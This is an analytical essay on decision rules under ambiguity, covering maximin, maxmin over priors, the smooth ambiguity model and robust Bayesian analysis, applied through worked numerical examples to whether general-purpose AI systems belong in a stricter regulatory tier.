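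*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that this principle does not match our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better, and that those practices cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. If that is right, a stricter tier is one precaution among several, and a regulator needs a separate reason to prefer it to, for example, closer monitoring after release.

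Legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but think any non-zero risk is enough, given the size of the harm. This is a much lower bar than Gardiner's, because a threat can have a non-zero probability without being realistic. Their argument also concerns the future development of very advanced AI, so it supports strict rules for the most capable models better than it supports them for every chatbot that a company markets for general use.

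### Whether general-purpose AI meets the conditions

Reliable odds are missing for many uses of general-purpose AI. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes uncertainty both about what the effects will be and whom they will reach, and about how likely they are. But the odds are harder to estimate for some uses than for others. A developer can measure how often a chatbot misreads a CV, but nobody can measure how often it will help a terrorist. And when nobody can name the effects, there are no values for maximin to compare. Rawls noticed a similar problem in his own argument. Because the people he imagines can't list the circumstances they might face, he claims only that their reasoning is related to maximin.

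The condition about unacceptable outcomes also holds for only some uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that the capabilities, generality and depth of deployment of the most advanced AI may create major risks that are hard to anticipate or constrain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that without safeguards some of the harms could be severe and irreversible. A biological attack would meet the condition, because a regulator could change the system's tier afterwards but couldn't undo the attack. An unfair job shortlist is also harmful, but the applicant can challenge it and the employer can run the selection again. Reversibility matters because maximin makes little sense when people can recover their losses and choose again.

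Defenders of precaution for AI must also show that the stricter option guarantees an acceptable outcome. In the example, the higher tier still leaves society at −130 if a harmful use spreads, which society might be able to tolerate. But if the feared outcome is human extinction, an audit that only makes it less likely leaves it possible under both tiers. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer the higher tier and, if anything, favours a ban.

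The hardest condition to meet is that society cares little for the gains it would forgo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes possible transformative benefits in medicine, education, clean technology, agriculture and other fields, and its first principle is that policy should balance benefits against material risks. A government that takes this view doesn't meet the condition. In the example, the higher tier guarantees an expected value of at least 39, while the standard tier is worth 95 if misuse turns out to be limited, and few governments would treat that difference of 56 units as unimportant.

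A defender of precaution can point out that placing a general-purpose system in the higher tier doesn't mean giving up the technology. Under limited misuse, the stricter duties reduce the system's value by 26 units, from 95 to 69. This resembles Gardiner's argument that the world economy can bear the cost of cutting emissions. Whether the argument works depends on the duties. A company can test for dangerous capabilities before release without taking anything away from most users, but a separate conformity assessment for every possible use could keep a useful product off the market.

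According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as allowing for large gains, because some outcomes may be so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This makes the condition easier to meet when the risk is mass death, but it helps less if the forgone gains include medical treatments, because then lives are at stake on both sides. The Rawlsian argument is therefore strongest for inexpensive duties aimed at catastrophic misuse of capable models. It is much weaker as a defence of imposing the full high-risk duties by default on any product with an open-ended purpose.

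### Sunstein's case against maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows four exceptions. In the first two, the worst case is either bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that expected value already favours removing it, so regulators don't need a special rule. The third is a distribution with a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Since expected value favours the standard tier in the example, a regulator who wants the higher tier has to rely on something like this last exception. Even there, Sunstein sees a difficulty if removing the danger would be very costly or would sacrifice large gains.

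That difficulty may make the Rawlsian argument trivial. Everyone will agree to a precaution that imposes almost no burden, even without a theory, but if the burden is large, the condition about gains fails and the theory no longer applies. Disputes about tiers nearly always concern precautions that impose some burden.

A partial reply is that regulators can compare the sizes of possible gains and losses even without probabilities. Under the wide misuse model, the higher tier is better by 94 units. Under the limited model, it is worse by 26. A regulator with no usable weights could reasonably accept a possible loss of 26 to avoid a possible loss of 94. This is a sensible defense of the higher tier, but it goes beyond maxmin, under which the regulator would choose the higher tier even if it were only one unit better in the bad case and a hundred units worse in the good one. The defense also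 weakens as the regulator gains better reasons to trust the 90% and 10% weights.

Soon after the first edition of Rawls's book appeared, economists also objected that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Someone with an ordinary dislike of risk would accept a slightly worse minimum outcome for a good chance of much more. The standard reply is that aversion to risk describes how people respond to known probabilities, and maximin is for cases where the probabilities are unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls also denied that his choosers have a taste for safety, since even a keen gambler would want to protect the freedom to gamble later.

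That reply fails when the regulator knows that the probability p lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Under maximin over outcomes, the regulator would still choose the higher tier, which looks like a severe aversion to risk. Maxmin over priors leads to the standard tier, because even 0.05% is far below 3.75%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version therefore avoids the objection in the case where it is most damaging, though it still bases the decision entirely on the most pessimistic estimate within whatever range the regulator accepts.

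Some economists, following Savage, deny that there is any uncertainty beyond risk, since every choice reveals a probability. A regulator who leaves a chatbot in the standard tier acts as if p were below 3.75%. But an observer can infer such a number from any choice, even an animal's, and that doesn't show there is evidence for it. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who don't know the odds should treat the possibilities as equally likely. If the regulator did this with the two models, the average p would be 8% and the higher tier would win by 54 to 20. But if the limited misuse model were divided into nine variants, each with a p of 0.5%, equal weights on the ten models would bring the average back to 2% and the standard tier would win. Maxmin avoids this arbitrariness because dividing a model doesn't change the worst case.

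Complete ignorance of probabilities is also rare in regulation. Officials can usually place a risk between two figures, even if they can't be more precise, so the older maximin rule applies only in unusual cases. Maxmin still applies because it needs only a range, but the choice of range then determines the result.

A society that paid whatever it took to remove each uncertain catastrophe could run out of money for less severe but almost certain harms. Similarly, if AI regulators put every open-ended system in the higher tier, their auditors would have less time for hiring tools with well-documented errors. The best answer is to apply maxmin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, to the whole programme of regulation instead of to one product at a time, so that the worst case includes neglected hazards. This approach is coherent, but it requires far more information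 than a decision about a single chatbot, and it could put fewer general-purpose systems in the higher tier.

Sunstein also warns regulators about "miracles", unlikely or uncertain successes with enormous payoffs, as a possible mirror image of worst cases. The example leaves them out by fixing the benefits in advance. If the benefits were also ambiguous, a regulator using maxmin would tend to value them at the low end of their range and harms at the high end. A new use of a general-purpose model might cure a disease, but it would barely count until someone had good evidence that it worked. People who think open-ended AI has unusually large and uncertain benefits therefore have a reason to reject maxmin, even if they agree that the harms are just as uncertain.

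### Who decides which models are credible

The mathematics doesn't determine what belongs in C. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if guided by some set of priors, but it doesn't show that the set is reasonable. In the example, the tier depends on whether the regulator admits any model with p above 3.75%, so the regulator effectively chooses the tier when deciding which models to admit, before applying the rule.

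One natural way to set the range of credible estimates is to ask a panel. *Undominated monopoly regulation* (2024), which studies how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator doesn't know, suggests that the set of priors may come from committee members who disagree. With tiers, this gives the most pessimistic member the deciding vote. If eleven members think p is below 1% and a twelfth thinks it is 4%, the system goes into the higher tier by 62 to 60. Adding members can only make the verdict stricter, since a new estimate can raise the top of the range but never lower it. In a political dispute, companies would soon try to have the pessimistic estimate declared unscientific, and campaigners would need only one expert to keep it in the range.

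A credibility test could reduce the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the bioethicist David Resnik's proposal that a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it by standards such as coherence, precedent, analogy and explanatory power. A story about an AI system that helps an amateur make a pathogen could pass if each step matched known biology and known behaviour. But Resnik separates plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible in his sense even if people think it is almost impossible. To apply maxmin and choose a tier, the regulator also needs to know whether p could be 15.5% or only 3%, and the plausibility of wide misuse doesn't establish that.

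The people who choose the risk models may also have a stake in the result. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the EU's concept of systemic risk is a proxy for uncertainty about general-purpose models, and that the AI Act lets the companies that provide those models decide much of what the concept covers. A maxmin regulator who did the same would let the companies set the top of the range. They could lower it without falsifying anything, by treating the more alarming scenarios as too speculative to model. An independent panel would have different biases, but it wouldn't bear the compliance costs of the higher tier.

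A fairly good procedural answer is to settle the entry requirements for models of misuse before looking at any particular AI system. A regulator could publish the evidence such a model needs, require the people who built it to defend a numerical range, and set a date for reviewing it. Setting the upper limit would still take judgement, but nobody could quietly change it after learning which product it would disadvantage.

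### Ambiguity is not generality

Maxmin depends on the spread of credible probabilities, not on how many things a system can do. Suppose a company sells a new tool for one purpose, controlling the valves in a chemical plant, and experts can say only that p lies between 0.5% and 15.5%. The tool's lowest expected values are −55 in the standard tier and 39 in the higher one, so it goes into the higher tier, just as the general-purpose system does. A general-purpose system with a long record and a well-established p of 2% would go into the standard tier with the ordinary narrow tool.

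A maxmin regulator can therefore use generality only as an imperfect sign of ambiguity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines frontier AI by capability and includes models at the frontier of specialised fields as well as general-purpose ones. The risks of some of those specialised models may be just as poorly known. Conversely, an open-ended chatbot that runs on an old, modest model may have many uses but little power to do serious harm in any of them, so even the most pessimistic credible p is low.

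This affects how a default rule should let a company leave the higher tier. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can leave that tier by consistently excluding the high-risk uses. Under maxmin, an exclusion counts only if it lowers the highest credible probability of harm to 3.75% or less. A contract clause would achieve that if customers obeyed it. A safeguard that withstood serious attempts to break it could also achieve it, even if the company still advertised the product for every purpose.

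## The case for giving uncertainty a limited extra weight

Under maxmin the most pessimistic credible estimate decides the tier, and under expected value a lack of evidence makes no difference. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule between the two. A regulator who follows it keeps every credible model in the calculation but must choose how much extra weight to give those under which an option does badly.

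### Averaging over models

The regulator first works out an option's expected value under each model, as with maxmin. Next, the regulator applies an increasing function φ to each of those values. Finally, the regulator averages the results, weighting each model by how likely it is to be right. For an option f and n models, this gives

V(f) = w₁φ(E₁[u(f)]) + … + wₙφ(Eₙ[u(f)])

Here E₁[u(f)] is the expected value of f if model 1 is correct, and w₁ is the weight on that model. The option with the larger V is better.

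If φ is a straight line, the ranking is the same as under expected value. If φ is concave, it rises more steeply at low values than at high ones, so a loss under one model outweighs an equal gain under another. The regulator then dislikes anything that spreads out an option's expected values across the models without changing their average. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion this way, by analogy with risk aversion, which is a dislike of spread in the payoffs themselves.

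One of their examples is a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different answers. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, yet trust that figure less than a 20% chance in a lottery and act on it more cautiously. A regulator who has one model that predicts limited misuse and another that predicts wide misuse is in much the same position.

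The theory assumes that people maximize expected utility both when they know the odds and when they bet on which model is right, though perhaps with more caution in the second case. The shape of φ measures that extra caution. The theory also assumes that people value an ordinary option by what it would be worth under each model.

Klibanoff and colleagues say the main advantage of their model is that it separates ambiguity from the attitude to it. The weights describe what the regulator believes, and φ describes how much the regulator dislikes not knowing. Under maxmin, the set of priors reflects both. If a regulator raises the top of its range for p from 10% to 15.5%, outsiders can't tell whether it received alarming evidence or became more cautious. Under the smooth model, new evidence should change the weights but not φ. A legislature could therefore fix φ for all systems and let experts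 set the weights. A company that wanted a lighter tier would then have to argue about the evidence.

### The two systems under the smooth model

A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. Linear and exponential functions are the only ones for which adding the same amount to every option under every model never changes the ranking. A benefit common to both tiers therefore doesn't affect which tier is chosen, as with maxmin.

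The output of φ has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it into a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the regulator would consider exactly as good as the option. For the general-purpose system in the standard tier, which is worth 95 under limited misuse and −55 under wide misuse, the calculation at α = 0.01 is

0.9 × exp(−0.95) + 0.1 × exp(0.55) = 0.5214

−ln(0.5214) / 0.01 = 65.1

The same steps give the other figures for this system.

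| α | Standard tier | Higher tier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 80 | 66 | Standard |
| 0.005 | 73.8 | 65.8 | Standard |
| 0.01 | 65.1 | 65.6 | Higher |
| 0.02 | 41.6 | 65.0 | Higher |
| Without limit (maxmin) | −55 | 39 | Higher |

The regulator's choice of tier for the general-purpose system changes at an α of about 0.0098. The narrow tool has only one credible value of p, so its certainty equivalents stay at 80 and 66 whatever α is, and it remains in the standard tier. A regulator with an α above that therefore puts the two systems in different tiers even though their average risk is the same.

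The ambiguity premium is the value a decision maker would give up to remove ambiguity while the average estimate stays the same. At α = 0.01, it is 80 − 65.1 = 14.9 units for the standard tier and 66 − 65.6 = 0.4 units for the higher tier. The 14.5-unit difference slightly exceeds the standard tier's 14-unit lead on average, so the higher tier is narrowly preferred. The premiums differ because the two models' values are 150 units apart in the standard tier and only 30 apart in the higher one. For small α, the premium is roughly α/2 times the variance of those values, so a gap five times as wide makes the premium about 25 times as large.

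The smooth rule also removes the veto that maxmin gives to the most pessimistic member of a panel. Under maxmin, one expert's estimate of 4% was enough to put a system in the higher tier. If the other eleven experts put p at 1% and the regulator weights all twelve equally, the smooth rule with α = 0.01 favors the standard tier by about 87 to 67. The twelfth expert still affects the result, but could change the tier only with a much higher estimate or more support.

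But the smooth rule requires more from the regulator than maxmin does: a weight for every model and φ, rather than only a range. If nobody can defend the weights of 90% and 10%, the formula may look more precise than it is, so the regulator has reason to try other weights before acting on the result.

### When ambiguity aversion leads to less precaution

A regulator who dislikes ambiguity more will not necessarily take more precautions, as Gollier (2011) shows in *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices*. He studies an investor who divides money between a safe asset and an uncertain one, and finds that greater ambiguity aversion can make the investor hold more of the uncertain asset.

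An earlier version of the paper, Gollier (2009), gives a numerical example in which an investor has 2 units of wealth and two models of the uncertain asset. Both models have the same average return, but one, which has a weight of 5%, has a wider spread of returns. Each unit of wealth above 3 is worth 0.3 times as much to the investor as each unit below. An investor with little ambiguity aversion puts 1 unit into the uncertain asset. The holding rises to 1.204 units when the coefficient of ambiguity aversion is 50, and it approaches 4/3 as the coefficient grows without limit.

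This happens because an ambiguity-averse investor acts as if the less attractive model were more likely. Under the more attractive model, a good year brings a return of 100%, so a holding of 1 reaches 3 units of wealth. Under the other model, a fairly good year brings only 75%, so the investor needs a holding of 4/3 to reach the same wealth. Giving the less attractive model more weight therefore leads the investor to buy more of the asset.

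Gollier also finds conditions that rule out such a reversal. One is that the models can be ordered so that, from each model to the next, high returns become steadily more likely relative to low ones. The two misuse models meet this condition because they differ only in the chance that a harmful use spreads. In the tier example, a larger α can only favour the higher tier.

It is less clear whether uncertainty favors strict duties if the regulator is also unsure what those duties cost. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate model with a similar conflict. In the model, aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, or about the economic damage, increases the optimal level of emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost-effectiveness of those cuts reduces it.

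The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on the kind of precaution. Insurance economists distinguish self-insurance, which shrinks a loss if it happens, from self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2013) shows that ambiguity aversion raises demand for self-insurance but may lower demand for self-protection. The paper mostly studies cases where the probability of a single bad event is ambiguous.

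An ambiguity-averse person acts as if a loss were more likely, which makes a measure that pays off after a loss more attractive. Self-protection instead lowers the probability of the loss. The person bears its cost whether or not the loss happens, and money is worth most to someone who has just suffered a loss. Acting as if the loss were more likely therefore makes the cost matter more, while the benefit of lowering the probability by one percentage point stays the same. Alary and colleagues derive this result for people who become less averse to risk as they get richer, for losses that are serious enough, and for measures that don't reduce the ambiguity.

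In AI regulation, incident response resembles self-insurance because it limits the damage after misuse has begun. A company can do this by quickly withdrawing a feature, blocking an attacker or warning victims. Pre-release testing resembles self-protection because it makes a harmful release less likely. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk include both.

The tier example can show how they differ. The table compares four hypothetical measures, each added on its own to the general-purpose system in the standard tier. Each measure is worth 2 units on average before its cost, and the last column gives its value to a regulator with α = 0.01.

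| Measure | Gain under limited misuse | Gain under wide misuse | Average gain | Gain in certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response that cuts the loss by a tenth | 0.5 | 15.5 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Testing that lowers p by 0.2 percentage points under both models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Testing that lowers p by a tenth under both models | 0.5 | 15.5 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Testing that lowers p only if misuse is limited | 2.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

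A regulator who goes by expected value would pay the same for two safeguards with the same expected benefit. An ambiguity-averse regulator pays more for the one that works best when misuse is widespread. If testing removes the same proportion of the danger under every model of the risk, it is as valuable as incident response. The economist Arthur Snow made this assumption and found that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection. If testing works only when people misuse the system in ways that testers expected, ambiguity aversion makes testing less valuable, because such testing widens the gap between the good case and the bad one. Much pre-release testing may work this way, since testers can check only for misuse they have imagined.

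In the example, a unit of benefit is always worth the same, so the table leaves out the extra weight of giving up a unit after a loss. With that weight included, a regulator with α = 0.01 would give up less than 2 units for the testing that lowers p equally under both models.

Timing may strengthen the case for testing. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers people who must make the effort before the uncertainty resolves, as a company does when it tests before release. It derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both kinds of precaution. The value of incident response depends on its reliability. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that ambiguity aversion lowers the demand for insurance when buyers are unsure whether the insurer will pay. A company's promise to withdraw a dangerous model is like such insurance, since withdrawal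 does little once outsiders have downloaded copies.

The higher tier in the example cuts the loss caused by a harmful use from 1000 units to 200. It therefore works like self-insurance, which is why ambiguity aversion favours it. The same argument might give much less support to a real higher tier that consisted mainly of checks for known problems.

### Where α would come from

The tier depends on whether α is above or below 0.0098, and the theory doesn't determine which value a regulator should use. One way to choose a value is to ask officials about simple cases. Suppose an option is worth 0 under one model and 100 under another, and the two models are equally likely to be right. An official who values this option the same as a guaranteed 44 has an α of about 0.005. An answer of 38 implies an α of about 0.01, and 28 implies about 0.02. Officials who would give up at most 12 units from the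 average of 50 to remove this uncertainty are therefore close to the point where the general-purpose system changes tier.

These values depend on the unit of benefit, so using α from another study requires converting it. In Gollier's example, the investor's behaviour begins to change at a coefficient of about 20, far above 0.0098, but the expected values under his two models differ by only about 0.05 units, while here they differ by 150.

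The size of the decision matters for the same reason. Suppose α is 0.005, so a single general-purpose system stays in the standard tier. If ten companies release similar systems and the same misuse model is true of them all, ten times as much is at stake. Deciding about all ten together has the same effect as deciding about one with an α of 0.05, which puts them all in the higher tier. A regulator would have to state whether α applies to each product or to the whole market.

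Laboratory work casts doubt on the convenient exponential form. In *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) used the smooth model to measure how strongly people disliked ambiguity. They found that absolute ambiguity aversion falls as people become better off, while aversion relative to the level of value stays constant. With the exponential form, absolute aversion never changes. A power function would fit their findings better, but it generally doesn't work for negative values such as −55, so the regulator would first have to decide what counts as zero.

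There is also evidence from policymakers. Berger and Bosetti (*Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, 2020) ran an experiment at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris with 80 subjects from 49 countries, including 43 climate negotiators. Each subject chose between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. A correct guess won €50, but only one respondent in 50 played for real money. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the others were more complicated.

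| Alternative to the known urn | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| Two experts disagree, one saying all red and the other all black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| A coin toss decides between all red and all black | 24 | 41 | 15 |

In the usual test, which uses an urn with an unknown mix, 57.5% of the policymakers were ambiguity-averse, 27.5% were neutral and 15% liked ambiguity. Among 189 students who faced the same choices, 70.4% were averse. The urn with two experts is the closest to a case of conflicting misuse models, and only about half of the policymakers preferred the known odds in that test.

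The coin toss tests whether people avoid ambiguity simply because they can't combine two stages of chance. That inability explains only some of the behaviour. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse policymakers, 22 were indifferent between the coin toss and the known urn, so they could apparently combine the two stages and still disliked unknown odds. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion need not be irrational.

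A more basic limit for choosing a tier is that the experiment shows the direction of people's preferences but not their strength. An official with an α of 0.001 and one with an α of 0.1 would both choose the known urn, but they would put the general-purpose system in different tiers. Private bets of €50 also differ greatly from decisions on behalf of the public, and the experiment does not show whether a public body should be ambiguity-averse at all.

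A dislike of ambiguous bets may not carry over to precautions either. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeded only if its members contributed enough in total. Making the odds ambiguous rather than known made no difference, on average, to how much people contributed, although a maxmin model predicted that they would contribute more.

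Economists have applied the smooth model to climate policy, where the evidence also supports several models. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal derive general results on how the best level of emission cuts changes with ambiguity aversion. These results help a government that already knows how averse it wants to be, but don't justify any particular degree of aversion. The most defensible course for an AI regulator is probably to treat α as a political choice, publish it before assessing any system, and report which decisions would change if it were half or twice as large.

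### Epstein's second urn

In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) objects that the model doesn't really separate ambiguity from the attitude toward it. If he is right, a regulator can't set α once and apply it to every system.

His thought experiment starts from a version of Ellsberg's urn with three balls, one red and the other two each blue or green. Their colours depend on a ball drawn from a second urn, which has one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportions. If the ball drawn is r, the first urn gets one ball of each colour. If it is b, the two balls that aren't red are both blue, and if it is g, they are both green.

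People who prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue because they know the odds of red should also prefer a bet on r to a bet on b. But a bet on the label is a bet on which model is right, and under the smooth model people treat such bets according to ordinary expected utility. This rules out, for these bets, the full pattern of choices that Ellsberg described. Epstein thinks people have more reason to show that pattern with the second urn, because they know less about it. The chance of drawing blue from the first urn is at least 1/9, while the chance of drawing b from the second could be zero.

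Epstein then supposes that the second urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and that the player learns at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. A bet on blue is now less ambiguous, so it should be worth more. But a player with no reason to favour b or g gave each label a weight of one third before learning this and still does. Since the weights haven't changed, only a change in φ can explain the higher value. If φ changes in this way, it is not a stable attitude, and Epstein sees no justification for measuring it in the laboratory and using it to study financial markets. The objection would apply equally to using it in AI regulation.

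Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left out part of the problem. The player doesn't know what is in the second urn, so the list of models should contain its possible compositions, not just the possible labels of the ball drawn. In their version the second urn has six balls, two labelled r, which leaves five possible compositions. The model then produces Ellsberg's pattern for bets on both urns, and more strongly for the second. If the player learns that the urn contains at least one b and one g, two of the five compositions are eliminated. The weights change, φ stays the same, and a bet on blue becomes more valuable. If the player learns the exact composition, only one model remains and the ambiguity disappears.

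Epstein partly anticipated this answer. He argued that if the second urn exists only in the player's mind, a defender can always save the theory by changing the list of models, so no choice could count against it. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the assumption can be tested when both urns are real, and that the list should be based on the player's information, not on the choices the theory needs to explain.

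Their reply deals well with the urns, but a regulator still has a practical problem, because the tier can depend on what counts as a model. Suppose the regulator treats general-purpose systems as a class in which either 5% or 15% will suffer wide misuse, with equal weight on each figure. The average p is still 2%, but the regulator now averages limited and wide misuse together before applying φ, so most of the spread becomes ordinary risk. At α = 0.01 the certainty equivalents are 79.7 for the standard tier and 66.0 for the higher one, so the general-purpose system goes back to the standard tier. Because a new AI system doesn't come with the instructions that settle how to describe an urn, a regulator would need a rule for what counts as a model as well as a value of α.

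*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) later showed that both the weights and φ can be recovered from a person's choices between ordinary options, without bets on which model is right. It studies the case where the person believes that data could reveal the true model. This assumption suits frequent misuse, such as fraud, because a few years of incident reports could show which model was closer to the truth. It suits a rare catastrophe less well, since a regulator can't wait for repeated disasters to find out how likely they were.

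The smooth rule also depends on an adequate list of models. *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, by Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, distinguishes uncertainty about which model to use from misspecification, where the correct model may not be on the list. A chatbot use that nobody has imagined is in neither the limited nor the wide misuse model, so it doesn't affect the certainty equivalents, however large α is.

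## The case for testing a range of probability estimates

A regulator who uses robust Bayesian analysis considers a range of weights for the two models of misuse, rather than only 90% and 10%, and checks whether the choice of tier depends on the weights.

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, a person starts from one prior and revises it by a fixed formula as evidence arrives. The statistician James Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the robust version as the study of how sensitive the answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes a stricter statement by Berger that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and every reasonable model of the data would lead to roughly the same answer. This tests an existing answer, whereas maxmin and the smooth rule produce one. Rios Insua and Ruggeri, in *Robust Bayesian Analysis*,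 present robust analysis as a reply to the old complaint that Bayesian results depend on subjective inputs.

The analyst lists the priors that a reasonable person might hold, computes the answer under each, and reports the lowest and highest answers. According to Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, the answer is robust if that range is small. For a choice between two tiers, the width of the range matters less than whether every prior leads to the same tier.

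### Varying the weight on wide misuse

Let w be the weight on the wide misuse model, which was 10% in the example. The expected values for the general-purpose system are then

- standard tier: 95 − 150w
- higher tier: 69 − 30w

They are equal when 120w = 26, so when w is about 21.7%. At that weight the average p is 3.75%, the break-even probability.

| Weight on wide misuse | Average p | Standard tier | Higher tier | Better tier |
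|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 87.5 | 67.5 | Standard, by 20 |
| 10% | 2% | 80 | 66 | Standard, by 14 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 65 | 63 | Standard, by 2 |
| 30% | 5% | 50 | 60 | Higher, by 10 |

Suppose the regulator can say only that the weight should be between 5% and 20%. The standard tier is the best choice throughout that range, so the regulator can adopt it without settling on a weight. If the range is 5% to 30%, different priors lead to different tiers, and the regulator needs another rule or more evidence.

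Maxmin over the weights from 5% to 20% gives the same result, by 65 to 63, because an option that is better under every prior also has the better worst case. Maxmin put this system in the higher tier earlier only because the set of priors included a p of 15.5%, which means a weight of 100% on wide misuse. An expert convinced of the wide misuse model holds that prior, but a regulator who has heard both sides has less reason to hold it.

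Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, describes two ways to interpret a set of priors. In Berger's tradition, every prior in the set must be a sensible belief by itself, while on the other interpretation only the set as a whole has to be reasonable. The sensitivity test belongs to Berger's tradition, which is a good reason to leave out a certainty that the regulator doesn't share, but it doesn't show that the range should stop at 20%.

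A regulator can also build the range outwards from its best estimate, using what statisticians call an ε-contamination class:

prior = (1 − ε) × best estimate + ε × any other opinion

Here ε is the share of the weight that the regulator would give to somebody who disagreed. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) studies how much answers can change across the resulting class of priors. With a best estimate of 10% and an ε of 10%, the weight on wide misuse runs from 9% to 19%, and the standard tier is better throughout that range. With an ε of 20%, the weight runs from 8% to 28%, and the better tier depends on the prior. The standard tier is better under every prior in the class only up to an ε of about 13%. That leaves little room for doubt about a new kind of AI system, so a verdict that looks comfortable at 80 to 66 is only moderately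 robust.

### Choosing when the priors disagree

Maxmin is one way to choose when priors in the range support different choices. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) calls it Gamma-minimax and treats it as a decision rule that an ambiguity-averse person may add to the analysis. Another is minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. The two rules can lead to opposite choices.

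| Priors considered | Rule | Standard tier | Higher tier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from 5% to 30% | Lowest expected value | 50 | 60 | Higher |
| Weights from 5% to 30% | Largest regret | 10 | 20 | Standard |
| The two models taken alone | Lowest expected value | −55 | 39 | Higher |
| The two models taken alone | Largest regret | 94 | 26 | Higher |

If the probability of wide misuse is between 5% and 30%, the standard tier falls at most 10 units short of the higher tier, which happens at 30%. The higher tier falls as much as 20 units short of the standard tier, which happens at 5%, so the standard tier has the smaller maximum shortfall. The result changes if the regulator considers only the two models and ignores their probabilities. One model then treats wide misuse as certain, and the standard tier can fall 94 units short.

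Because there are only two tiers and their values change in a straight line as the probability rises, minimax regret gives the same choice as acting on the midpoint of the range. The midpoint of 5% and 30% is 17.5%, below the critical 21.7%, while the midpoint of 0 and 100% is 50%, well above it. A company that wanted the standard tier could therefore benefit from arguing for a lower bottom end. Under maxmin, that argument would not help because only the top end counts.

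*Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions* (Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the worst case can be a poor guide. The task is to estimate a quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. Three priors, after updating, give distributions centred on 0, 0.5 and 1. The first is very vague, with a variance of 10, and the last is very precise, with a variance of 0.1. The worst-case rule picks 0, the centre of the vague distribution, because the expected loss is highest under that distribution whatever the estimate. If the precise distribution is right, this choice raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 1.1. Most of the loss under the vague distribution is unavoidable, and minimax regret counts only the avoidable part. It therefore picks 0.5, which raises the expected loss under the precise distribution only to 0.35.

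Arias-Nicolás and his co-authors dislike both rules and prefer to minimise the proportional increase in loss. But a proportional increase is meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, which units of social benefit don't have.

Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, raises a similar worry about public officials. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 40% and 60%. One bet costs $50 and pays $110 on heads, and another costs the same and pays $110 on tails. Each has a worst-case expected loss of $6, so someone following maxmin would reject each, although at least one is favourable whatever the coin's bias. Taking both would guarantee a gain of $10. Weisbach asks whether the public would want officials to choose like this, and suggests that it might do better with officials who follow the usual axioms.

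He also describes a compromise that goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, in which the decision maker splits the weight between the worst case and the best case. Under this rule, over the range from 5% to 30%, the standard tier is the better choice unless the worst case gets more than two thirds of the weight.

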